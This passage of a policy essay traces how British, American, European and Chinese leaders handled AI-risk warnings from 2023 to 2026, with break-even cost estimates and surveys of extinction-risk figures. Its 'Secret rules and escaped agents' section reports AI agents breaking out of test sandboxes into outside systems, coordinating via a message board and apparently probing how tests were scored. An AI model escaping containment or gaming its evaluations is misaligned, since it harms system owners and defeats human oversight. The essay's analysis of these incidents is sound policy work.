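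Sunak had announced that money in April, mainly to help Britain build and use its own AI models. By October the taskforce's main job was testing other developers' models for dangers. The timing is consistent with the warnings having prompted this change, but Sunak has not published any record of what persuaded him.

On 26 October he spoke at the Royal Society, whose members Thatcher had warned about the climate in 1988. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) he quoted the extinction statement in full, then said that people did not need to be "losing sleep over" the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be very serious, however unlikely they were, and because many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning. This is the reasoning behind the break-even formula, without the numbers.

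Sunak decided against early regulation because he wanted to encourage innovation and doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He announced an AI Safety Institute instead, so that AI companies would no longer be "marking their own homework". In the same speech he mentioned almost £1 billion for a supercomputer.

Testing cost little enough that a small probability of disaster could justify it. Suppose an AI disaster would cost Britain £1 trillion, the figure that Wood and colleagues put on the Covid-19 response. If the taskforce's £100 million averted 1 percent of that loss, the spending would break even at a 1 percent probability of disaster. But the institute could not stop a company from releasing a model, so its tests would prevent harm only if the company or a minister acted on the results. Sunak planned to act in stages, but he never said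 what test result would lead to a law.

Sunak also held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. He invited China over objections, arguing that a serious strategy had to include all the leading AI powers. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they did not agree on any limits. Sunak proposed a panel of experts modelled on the IPCC. Bengio later chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, which first appeared in full in January 2025.

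Sunak lost the July 2024 election. Labour had promised binding rules for the companies making the most powerful models, but Keir Starmer's government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. It kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasise crime and national security. The institute continued to publish tests of new models.

### What alarmed Biden

Biden heard from many more people than Sunak did. In the spring of 2023 his council of science advisers met him privately to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, the American Institute of Physics reported. That April, officials showed him how ChatGPT worked, along with fake videos of himself and an AI-generated image of his dog, Commander (Good Morning America, *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, 2023). In June he discussed AI with Barack Obama over lunch. He also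 met critics of the industry in San Francisco, among them Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who campaigns against harmful technology (KALW, *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence*, 2023). Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, led the policy work (Common Sense Media, *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*).

One weekend at Camp David, Biden and Reed watched "Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One", in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Fortune (2023) notes that the film opened on 12 July, that nobody has said when Biden watched it, and that the order was months in the making. The film therefore cannot have started the policy, and it probably mattered less to Biden than "WarGames" did to Reagan.

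Biden worried mostly about deception. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, report that he was struck by software that could imitate a voice from a three-second recording, and that fake images and sounds led him to prioritise labelling AI-generated material. He also thought the government had acted too late on social media. "We can't move at a normal government pace," he told his staff, according to his chief of staff, Jeff Zients. These accounts come from aides who spoke to reporters in the week of the signing and wanted to show a president in command of the subject. The accounts agree, but no minutes are available to check them against.

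Biden began by seeking voluntary commitments from AI companies, which required almost nothing of the government. On 21 July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed at the White House to let outsiders test their models before release and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, with no penalty if they broke their word.

### The reporting threshold

The executive order that Biden signed on 30 October went further. It directed agencies to work on fraud, discrimination, jobs and privacy, and covered catastrophic risks under the heading of "dual-use foundation models". *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines these as large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts to make biological weapons, automating powerful cyber attacks, or deceiving people to evade "human control or oversight".

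Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require the developers of such models to tell the government about their training plans, their protection against theft and the results of their safety tests. The requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations until the Commerce Department chose a better criterion. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in about twelve days and the biological one in about 17 minutes.

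Outside estimates put the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at about a fifth of the general threshold, so Biden's threshold was aimed at the next generation of models. Officials can apply such a threshold before training starts, because a company knows how much computing it plans to use. But computing is only a rough guide to danger, since developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less of it. Companies that crossed the threshold only had to report to the government. Biden did not say what the government would do if a company reported a dangerous result, and he could not have created a licensing system without Congress.

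In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

### Trump's revocation and Vance's speech

Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, within hours of his inauguration (Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Three days later he signed an order making "global AI dominance" the policy of the United States. In it, he told his advisers to find and undo any agency actions under Biden's order that conflicted with that policy (Federal Register's *Executive Order 14179* (2025)).

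The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) justifies the new order as keeping a campaign promise and responding to "onerous and unnecessary government control" that Biden had imposed and that threatened American leadership. Neither this document nor the order discusses biological weapons or loss of control. Trump's officials objected to the burden of Biden's measures but did not address how likely or how large the danger was.

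Trump had not always played down the danger. In February 2024 he told Fox Business that AI might be the most dangerous thing there was, and his example, like Biden's, was a faked video of himself. But that July his party promised in its platform to repeal Biden's order, so he was committed to repeal before any official could brief him as president. The new order gave a leading role to David Sacks, his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a technology investor who opposed heavy regulation.

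Vice President JD Vance set out the argument more fully on 11 February 2025 at a summit in Paris, a successor to Bletchley. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety. He said that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* quotes him as saying that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". But he added that safety concerns would not all "go out the window" (Hodges, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025). The one danger he took seriously was that authoritarian governments would steal American AI and use it for surveillance and war.

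Vance also questioned the motives behind the warnings, saying that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, leaders should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. This is a fair question, and Europeans asked it about DuPont and CFCs in the 1980s. It applies to Altman and Hassabis, whose companies sell the technology they warned about, but much less to Bengio, a university professor, or Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely.

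Vance's fear that rules would crush start-ups and graduate students also applied poorly to the reporting requirement, because training a model with 10^26 operations in 2023 would have cost roughly $100 million, which only a few companies could afford. His objection applied more to the rest of Biden's order, which instructed dozens of agencies to take steps that could have affected firms of any size.

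More than 60 countries signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States and Starmer's government did not. The Associated Press (2025) described the American absence as part of a three-way rift with Europe and China.

Trump's officials kept the government's institute for testing AI models, which Biden had set up in the Commerce Department as the American counterpart of Sunak's. In June 2025 they renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in their action plan that July they directed it to assess the most capable models for national security risks. In June 2026 Trump signed another order that gave agencies some tasks similar to those Biden had given them but kept the companies' cooperation voluntary.

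### Von der Leyen and Xi

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, six weeks before Sunak did. She did not need to propose a new law, because the Commission had proposed one in 2021 to regulate uses of AI such as sorting job applications. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during the last months of negotiation, although France, Germany and Italy wanted companies to regulate themselves. The law sets the threshold for the strictest of these rules at 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's. Developers of models above it must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission can demand that they withdraw a model.

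These rules took effect in August 2025, and the law allowed the Commission to enforce them with fines from August 2026. By August 2025 von der Leyen was more worried that Europe was falling behind. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months. It did not propose to change the date for the most powerful models.

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. In the official text, his government called for AI to remain under human control at all times and condemned "technological monopolies" and unilateral coercion. Xi was therefore using the language of safety partly to object to US policy, so the text is weak evidence of what he feared.

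The official account of an April 2025 Politburo study session is better evidence, because its main audience was Chinese officials. After a lecture by Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University, Xi said AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities and asked for early-warning and emergency-response systems. China's binding rules on chatbots, in force since August 2023, deal largely with political content. An amendment to its cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, added a general commitment to monitor AI risks.

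### Cost and reversibility

| | Who brought the warning or the advice | How the leader presented the issue | Cost of the step | How easily a successor could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunak** | Heads of three laboratories | Unlikely, but too serious to ignore | £100 million at first | Easily, since no law required the institute |
| **Biden** | Aides, scientists, critics of the industry, Obama | A chance to avoid repeating the delay over social media | Reports from a few companies, and work for many agencies | With one signature |
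| **Trump** | His party's platform, and advisers such as Sacks | A race that regulation could lose | Less early information about new models | With one signature |
| **Von der Leyen** | Signatories of the 2023 statement, for the largest models | Rules that would make AI trustworthy | Compliance by companies across 27 countries | Only with the Parliament and the member states |
| **Xi** | Zheng, among others not on record | Development and state control together | Security reviews for public chatbots | Easily, if the party leadership agreed |

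Biden's order did not last, because a president can cancel a predecessor's order alone. Sunak's institute had no stronger legal basis, but it survived a change of government, as its American counterpart did. Trump, who had campaigned against government control of AI, ended the duty to report. Testing continued because it gave security officials information they wanted and the companies had agreed to it.

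The European law was harder to undo, but the Commission could still try to postpone parts of it once the political mood changed. The Montreal Protocol had avoided this problem with cuts that took effect unless two-thirds of its members voted to stop them. None of the five leaders arranged for stricter measures to take effect automatically if models became more dangerous.

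## The United States in 2026: a cancelled order, an export control and an accord

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The American government had no procedure for such a model, because Trump had revoked Biden's reporting requirement fifteen months earlier. By December Trump had cancelled one order on AI, signed two others and joined a voluntary agreement with six companies. During that time his officials also restricted two Anthropic models so severely that the company switched them off for 18 days.

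### Mythos and the banks

Anthropic shared Mythos with a small group of technology companies and banks so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then the chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*.

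*Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system* (Chiacu and Heavey, 2026) describes a Fox Business interview, recorded on 14 April, in which Trump was asked whether AI could undermine confidence in the banks. "Yeah, probably," he said, though he thought it could also make them safer. The interviewer then raised government safeguards such as a "kill switch", and Trump answered, "There should be." The phrase was the interviewer's and Trump proposed no mechanism, so his answer is weak evidence of a plan, but it was a change from January 2025, when he had treated safety rules as an obstacle.

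This warning was easier to act on than the extinction statement of 2023 because it described a specific danger that outsiders could test. Within weeks OpenAI had a model, GPT-5.5, that Britain's AI Security Institute found almost as capable as Anthropic's, so officials did not have to take Anthropic's word for the danger. The warning also affected banks, and Bessent could speak for them in the cabinet.

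Anthropic was poorly placed to warn the government, because in February the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over limits on military use of its models. By early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get round that label and use the new models. The White House had no published rule for deciding who could use a model, but it had already stopped Anthropic from sharing Mythos with more companies. It treated OpenAI's similar model less strictly.

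### The order Trump did not sign

In May, officials from several departments negotiated an executive order under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, describes the arguments over who would run the tests. The Commerce Department, which already had a testing centre, wanted to stay in charge, but the intelligence agencies wanted the job. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested that the government license models as it does drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him, saying that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

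Trump invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May but called it off when some were already on their way. David Sacks, who had resigned as Trump's AI adviser in late March, had phoned him that day. Sacks had still attended official briefings on the order, where he reportedly said he would not oppose it. He now told Trump that companies would in practice have to wait for approval, and that a later president could easily make the process compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies were developing advanced models, also called. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

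Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* adds that Trump had not been keen on the draft, so the calls may have confirmed a doubt he already had. They still reached him after weeks of negotiation, when the officials who had written the order had little chance to reply. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the order, and many Republicans did too, at least in principle. More than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter that week asking for compulsory testing and approval. A poll for the Future of Life Institute found that 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, but other surveys also found that most Republicans were worried about AI and jobs.

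Zuckerberg had a regular channel to the White House besides the telephone. In March Trump had put him on a council of technology advisers with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and Larry Ellison of Oracle. Trump left out Musk and Sam Altman, according to *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026), though Musk was evidently still able to reach him.

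### Ninety days cut to thirty

On 1 June Trump went over a new version of the order with his staff and Sacks, and on 2 June he signed it without a ceremony. It gave agencies up to 30 days, instead of 90, to examine a model before release. Sacks had secured the shorter period and blocked attempts to make the review compulsory. He and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, also obtained a clause stating that nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing.

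The cyber argument had prevailed, but in a narrow form. Trump gave several agencies 60 days to devise classified tests of hacking ability that would determine which models qualified for review. The White House announced, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models." A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although Biden's order had covered both dangers.

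Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought the order was a step in the right direction, but worried that the director of the National Security Agency had so much discretion that the government could use it against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. In the NOTUS article *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access to Advanced AI*, an advocate of AI safety rules said the White House had spent the previous year rejecting the whole subject and had now made "an immense shift".

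Cancelling the first order delayed the policy by twelve days, which probably did little harm. Even if Trump had signed on 21 May with the same 60-day deadline, agencies would have had until 20 July to finish their tests, well after the next crisis on 12 June. The effect of cutting the review by 60 days is harder to judge, because officials published no evidence about how long a proper test takes. A company that holds back a model for 90 days may lose its lead to a competitor, but agencies with only 30 days must mostly look for dangers they already know about.

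### Eighteen days offline

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with added safeguards for general use. Two days later Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, phoned Bessent to say that users could get round the safeguards on Anthropic's most powerful models. On the evening of Friday 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not tell foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

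Lutnick signed the letter, and Bessent had taken Jassy's call. Axios' "They screwed us", which reconstructs the episode from unnamed sources, attributes no decision to Trump. The two sides gave Axios very different accounts of what had gone wrong.

Officials claimed that Anthropic had released the model knowing people might bypass its safeguards, and that it at first refused to treat Amazon's report as a real problem. The administration was already suspicious of the company and had threatened it with export controls about two weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. The letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models' abilities.

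Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. It called the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models had them too. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix the problem and said it had withdrawn the foreign organisation's access without needing a threat.

Anthropic was disputing e, the share of the loss that the control would avert, and the break-even probability p* depends on e. Suppose switching off the models cost Anthropic and its customers $1 billion, and a major cyber attack would cost $50 billion. If the control would prevent half of that loss, it breaks even at a 4 percent chance of an attack. If attackers could use another company's model instead, so that the control prevents only a twentieth of the loss, p* rises to 40 percent. Lutnick needed to know whether other models had the same weakness, and the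 government published nothing about this.

Lawyers doubted he had the power to do it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as exporting it. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the power did not yet exist. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) objected that the government had disclosed neither the order nor its reasons. It added that some observers saw the letter as a continuation of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic.

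The letter also combined two different risks, since only selected partners had Mythos 5 while anybody could use Fable 5. Lutnick separated the two risks two weeks later, on 26 June, when he let a group of trusted American organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Sencer's 1976 memorandum had similarly combined making a vaccine with giving it to people.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work out procedures with the government for current and future models, and to report malicious use. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). On the same day John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

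Lutnick's control was easy to reverse, unlike an injection or a dismantled reactor, but it also did lasting harm that was less visible. European politicians called America's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI. Companies learned that they could release a model with official approval and lose it three days later. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 that month, it first limited the model to partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman accepted this but wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

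Sacks had warned that voluntary review would turn into licensing, and by the end of June something close to licensing existed. But Lutnick had used a 2018 export law, which he could have done without Trump's June order. The lack of an agreed procedure probably made such a drastic measure more likely. One official complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to honour an order, although the order's tests did not yet exist.

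### Secret rules and escaped agents

The agencies' 60 days ran out on 1 August. Three days later Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to go through a draft of the review framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling'* that the White House did not plan to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for its most important technology.

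Officials had a plausible reason for keeping the tests themselves secret, since attackers could learn from them what to look for. That reason applies much less to the rest of the framework, such as who decides that a model needs review and what happens if it fails. Biden had published his threshold of 10^26 operations, and attackers could do nothing with that number. The June order also ruled out mandatory licensing, so a bad result had no fixed consequence and the framework could not serve as a trigger.

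By then, some of the warnings were about things that had already happened. During an OpenAI test of hacking ability in July, the company's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of the test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been communicating through a message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

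Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into outside systems during tests, three times by early August and four by September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

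These incidents are strong evidence only that companies had lost control of agents in tests they had designed, and had not always noticed at once. The agents pursued goals close to the ones their testers had set, which is quite different from working against humanity. Sceptics could call loss of control speculation in 2023, but after July 2026 they had to argue about how serious it would become.

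The federal response to the break-ins came mainly from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. He opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic after about four months and wrote on X that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 150 million views, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

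Coxon had left Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares, so he could not profit from making its technology sound powerful. Senior researchers then supported him in public, and some gave the numbers that the 2023 statement had lacked.

| | View of the risk |
|---|---|
| **Evan Hubinger**, head of Anthropic's alignment science team | More than a 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade |
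| **Geoffrey Hinton**, Turing Award winner | A 10 percent risk of extinction is "not unreasonable" |
| **Paul Christiano**, former head of safety at the government's testing centre | A meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control very soon, in which most people could die |
| **Gary Marcus**, AI researcher and critic of the industry | Cyber attacks and disinformation are serious, but no realistic scenario kills everybody |

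The people who spoke up may not be typical. Anthropic attracts researchers who already worry about these dangers, and those who disagreed with Coxon had less reason to post about it. But the people who spoke up had seen more of the newest models than outside critics had.

Whether an expensive measure is justified depends on whether one accepts Hubinger's figure or Marcus's. Suppose a year's pause in development cost the United States $1 trillion and removed a tenth of the risk. Counting only American lives, at the $7 million each that Shulman and Thornley used, extinction would cost about $2,300 trillion, so the pause would break even at a probability (p*) of 0.4 percent. If China carried on and the pause removed only a hundredth of the risk, p* would be about 4 percent. Only Hubinger's estimate is high enough to justify the pause in either case. If the pause let a less careful competitor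 take the lead, it could increase the risk, and then no probability would justify it. Testing models for hacking ability is much cheaper and is justified on either view.

In July, about 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking for something between the two. They urged the government to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. That would have been a staged commitment, since officials could gain the ability to slow development before deciding whether to use it.

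Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". He thought the market, cooperation within the industry and contact with government could deal with the dangers. Sacks wrote that Anthropic should postpone its public share offering until Coxon's claims had been investigated. Neither addressed the July letter's request in the remarks The Next Web reported. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders said he would propose a law to pause development.

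Among company leaders, Dario Amodei called that month for the leading firms to slow down, and Musk and Altman wanted time for safety measures to catch up. Huang and Zuckerberg played down the danger.

### A new name and a voluntary accord

Trump hosted all these camps for lunch at the White House on 29 September. Huang sat on his right and Musk on his left, according to the seating plan he posted online. Amodei, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the heads of Google and Microsoft also came. Earlier that day, Trump had promised never to "stifle" a technology that he expected to outdo the industrial revolution (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*).

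He also signed an order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between two replacements. The legal definition stayed the same for the time being (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days to propose a new one to Congress. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than any human, the kind that Coxon was warning about. The order requires officials to use nearly the same word for a customer service chatbot, which makes it harder to discuss the danger of such a system separately.

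Trump and six executives also signed a one-page accord. Each company promised to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check that they worked, and have a board committee review the results. The accord stated that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign.

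| | Who decided | What companies had to do | If they refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Order of 2 June** | Trump | Offer models that were good at hacking for up to 30 days' review, if they chose to | No penalty |
| **Letter of 12 June** | Lutnick | Get a licence before any foreign person used Mythos 5 or Fable 5 | Penalties under export law |
| **Terms of 30 June** | Lutnick and Anthropic | Look for security risks, agree procedures and report malicious use | The controls could return |
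| **Accord of 29 September** | Trump and six executives | Set up controls, an outside audit and a board committee | No penalty |

The accord closely resembles how American companies handle their accounts. Listed companies must have internal financial controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee on the board. Congress strengthened those rules in 2002, after the auditors of the energy company Enron approved accounts that hid its debts. The changes made executives personally answerable for the accounts and created a body to inspect the auditors. The accord includes neither measure, and the AI companies choose the auditors who will judge them. AI auditors also lack the kind of settled standard that accountants apply.

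According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies already did some of what they promised. Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between the companies would reduce the danger. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, defended the accord as a balance between regulation and room to innovate, including in safety. OpenAI had stopped the launch of a new model over safety concerns the day before the lunch, which gave his view some support.

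Amodei and Huang could both sign because the text did not mention slowing down. Amodei told reporters afterwards that how to deal with the risks was "still under discussion". Like Ford with his show of hands, Trump got unanimity by asking about what everyone agreed on, though he could have read about the disagreement in the newspapers that month, which Ford could not.

### Clayton's task force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders were Ferguson, Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent would also be members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump wrote that the force would ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and protect Americans'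 interests. He asked it to deal with consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Clayton had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices company accounts, so he knew how audit systems work and how they fail. But Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, points out that his task force had no legal powers and no budget. Ferguson was investigating two of the companies he was now supposed to coordinate with, and Michael had dismissed Coxon's warning a few weeks earlier. None of the four leaders was an AI researcher. The task force reports to Trump and Wiles, so a warning from the agencies now has a defined route to the president. Whether Trump heeds an unwelcome warning depends on whether Clayton and Wiles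 pass it on and on who phones him afterwards.

### The elections and Xi

Voters worried mostly about AI's effect on work and bills, and the 2026 orders did little about either. On bills, Trump relied on promises from the companies. In March several pledged to pay for the electricity their data centres used, and at the September lunch executives agreed to give more money to schools or help cut energy costs in places that opposed new data centres. Trump was confident that the data centres would soon be "very popular".

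In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties had campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Extinction was not among the main themes. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the publication Transformer judged that the issue of AI had probably decided few races outside some local contests. It also judged that strong AI laws had become much more likely, partly because candidates backed by the industry's campaign groups had done badly. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trump can veto what it passes.

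When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Days later Trump played down the agreement, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." His reason for avoiding limits was still the one that had stopped the May order.

In Shenzhen in November, however, he and Xi discussed AI again, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, notes that he gave no details. The Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase Xi's government had used since 2023. According to Voice of America (2026), Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put that agreement in a written statement.

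## Which lessons carry over to advanced AI

Researchers often compare advanced AI to nuclear weapons, as does CIA director John Ratcliffe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison helps even where the two technologies differ, because a difference can show in advance that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons will probably fail for AI. Comparisons with flu, ozone depletion and reactor accidents can help in the same way, as long as one checks where each differs from AI.

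### No disasters to count

Governments can estimate the risk of a pandemic or a reactor accident by counting past ones. Nobody can make such a count for AI.

The closest case is the atomic bomb in 1939, which, like advanced AI, had not yet been built. But physicists knew from theory what to measure. Frisch and Peierls calculated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, and scientists in two countries could check the answer. Researchers have no theory that lets them calculate, from an AI model's properties, the chance that people will lose control of it.

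Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar events, by deriving it from a theory, or by personal judgement. The first two methods work for asteroids, because astronomers can estimate how often large impacts happen from thousands of recorded small ones, and can use physics to work out how much damage a large one would do. Probabilities of extinction by AI can rest only on judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call them "feelings dressed up as numbers".

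### Estimates a hundredfold apart

Estimates of existential risk from AI vary widely. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their main results. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting political events, spent months trying to persuade each other. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) adds the answers of AI models.

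| Who gave the estimate | What they estimated | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1,321 AI researchers, 2023** | Extinction or similarly permanent loss of power, no date | 5% | 0% to 100% |
| **AI experts in the 2022 tournament** | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | Half between 0.25% and 12% |
| **Superforecasters in the same tournament** | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | A quarter at 1% or more |
| **241 AI models, 2026** | Extinction or similarly permanent loss of power | 10% | Nine in ten between 3.5% and 15.8% |

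The AI models' estimates differ far less than people's do, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because the models were trained on much the same text. A minister who asks a chatbot for an estimate will get a number that looks more certain than the experts' disagreement justifies.

NASA's managers and engineers disagreed even more about the risk of losing a space shuttle, but the launch record eventually showed that the engineers were closer. Two shuttles were lost in 135 flights, which is close to the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. For AI, no comparable record can show which forecasters were right before it matters.

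Estimates of catastrophic risk depend partly on how the question defines a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. But a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, and the American government spent almost $100 billion on the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina. A leader who hears "a 10 percent chance of catastrophe" needs to ask how large a catastrophe the expert has in mind.

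How much the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts matters depends on the policy. The year-long pause in the last section would break even at an extinction risk of about 0.4 percent if it removed a tenth of that risk. The superforecasters' median estimate is just below 0.4 percent and the AI experts' is well above it, so a leader would have to choose between them. If $1 billion of testing removed a thousandth of the risk, it would break even at about 0.04 percent, and both medians would justify it.

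This calculation also assumes that the forecasters estimated the probability of disaster without the measure, which is what p means in the break-even formula. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that an asteroid forecast leaves out human attempts to deflect the asteroid, whereas nobody can say what AI development without any safety work would look like. If forecasters have already assumed that governments will test models, their figures are too low to use in deciding whether to test.

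### Warnings from the seller

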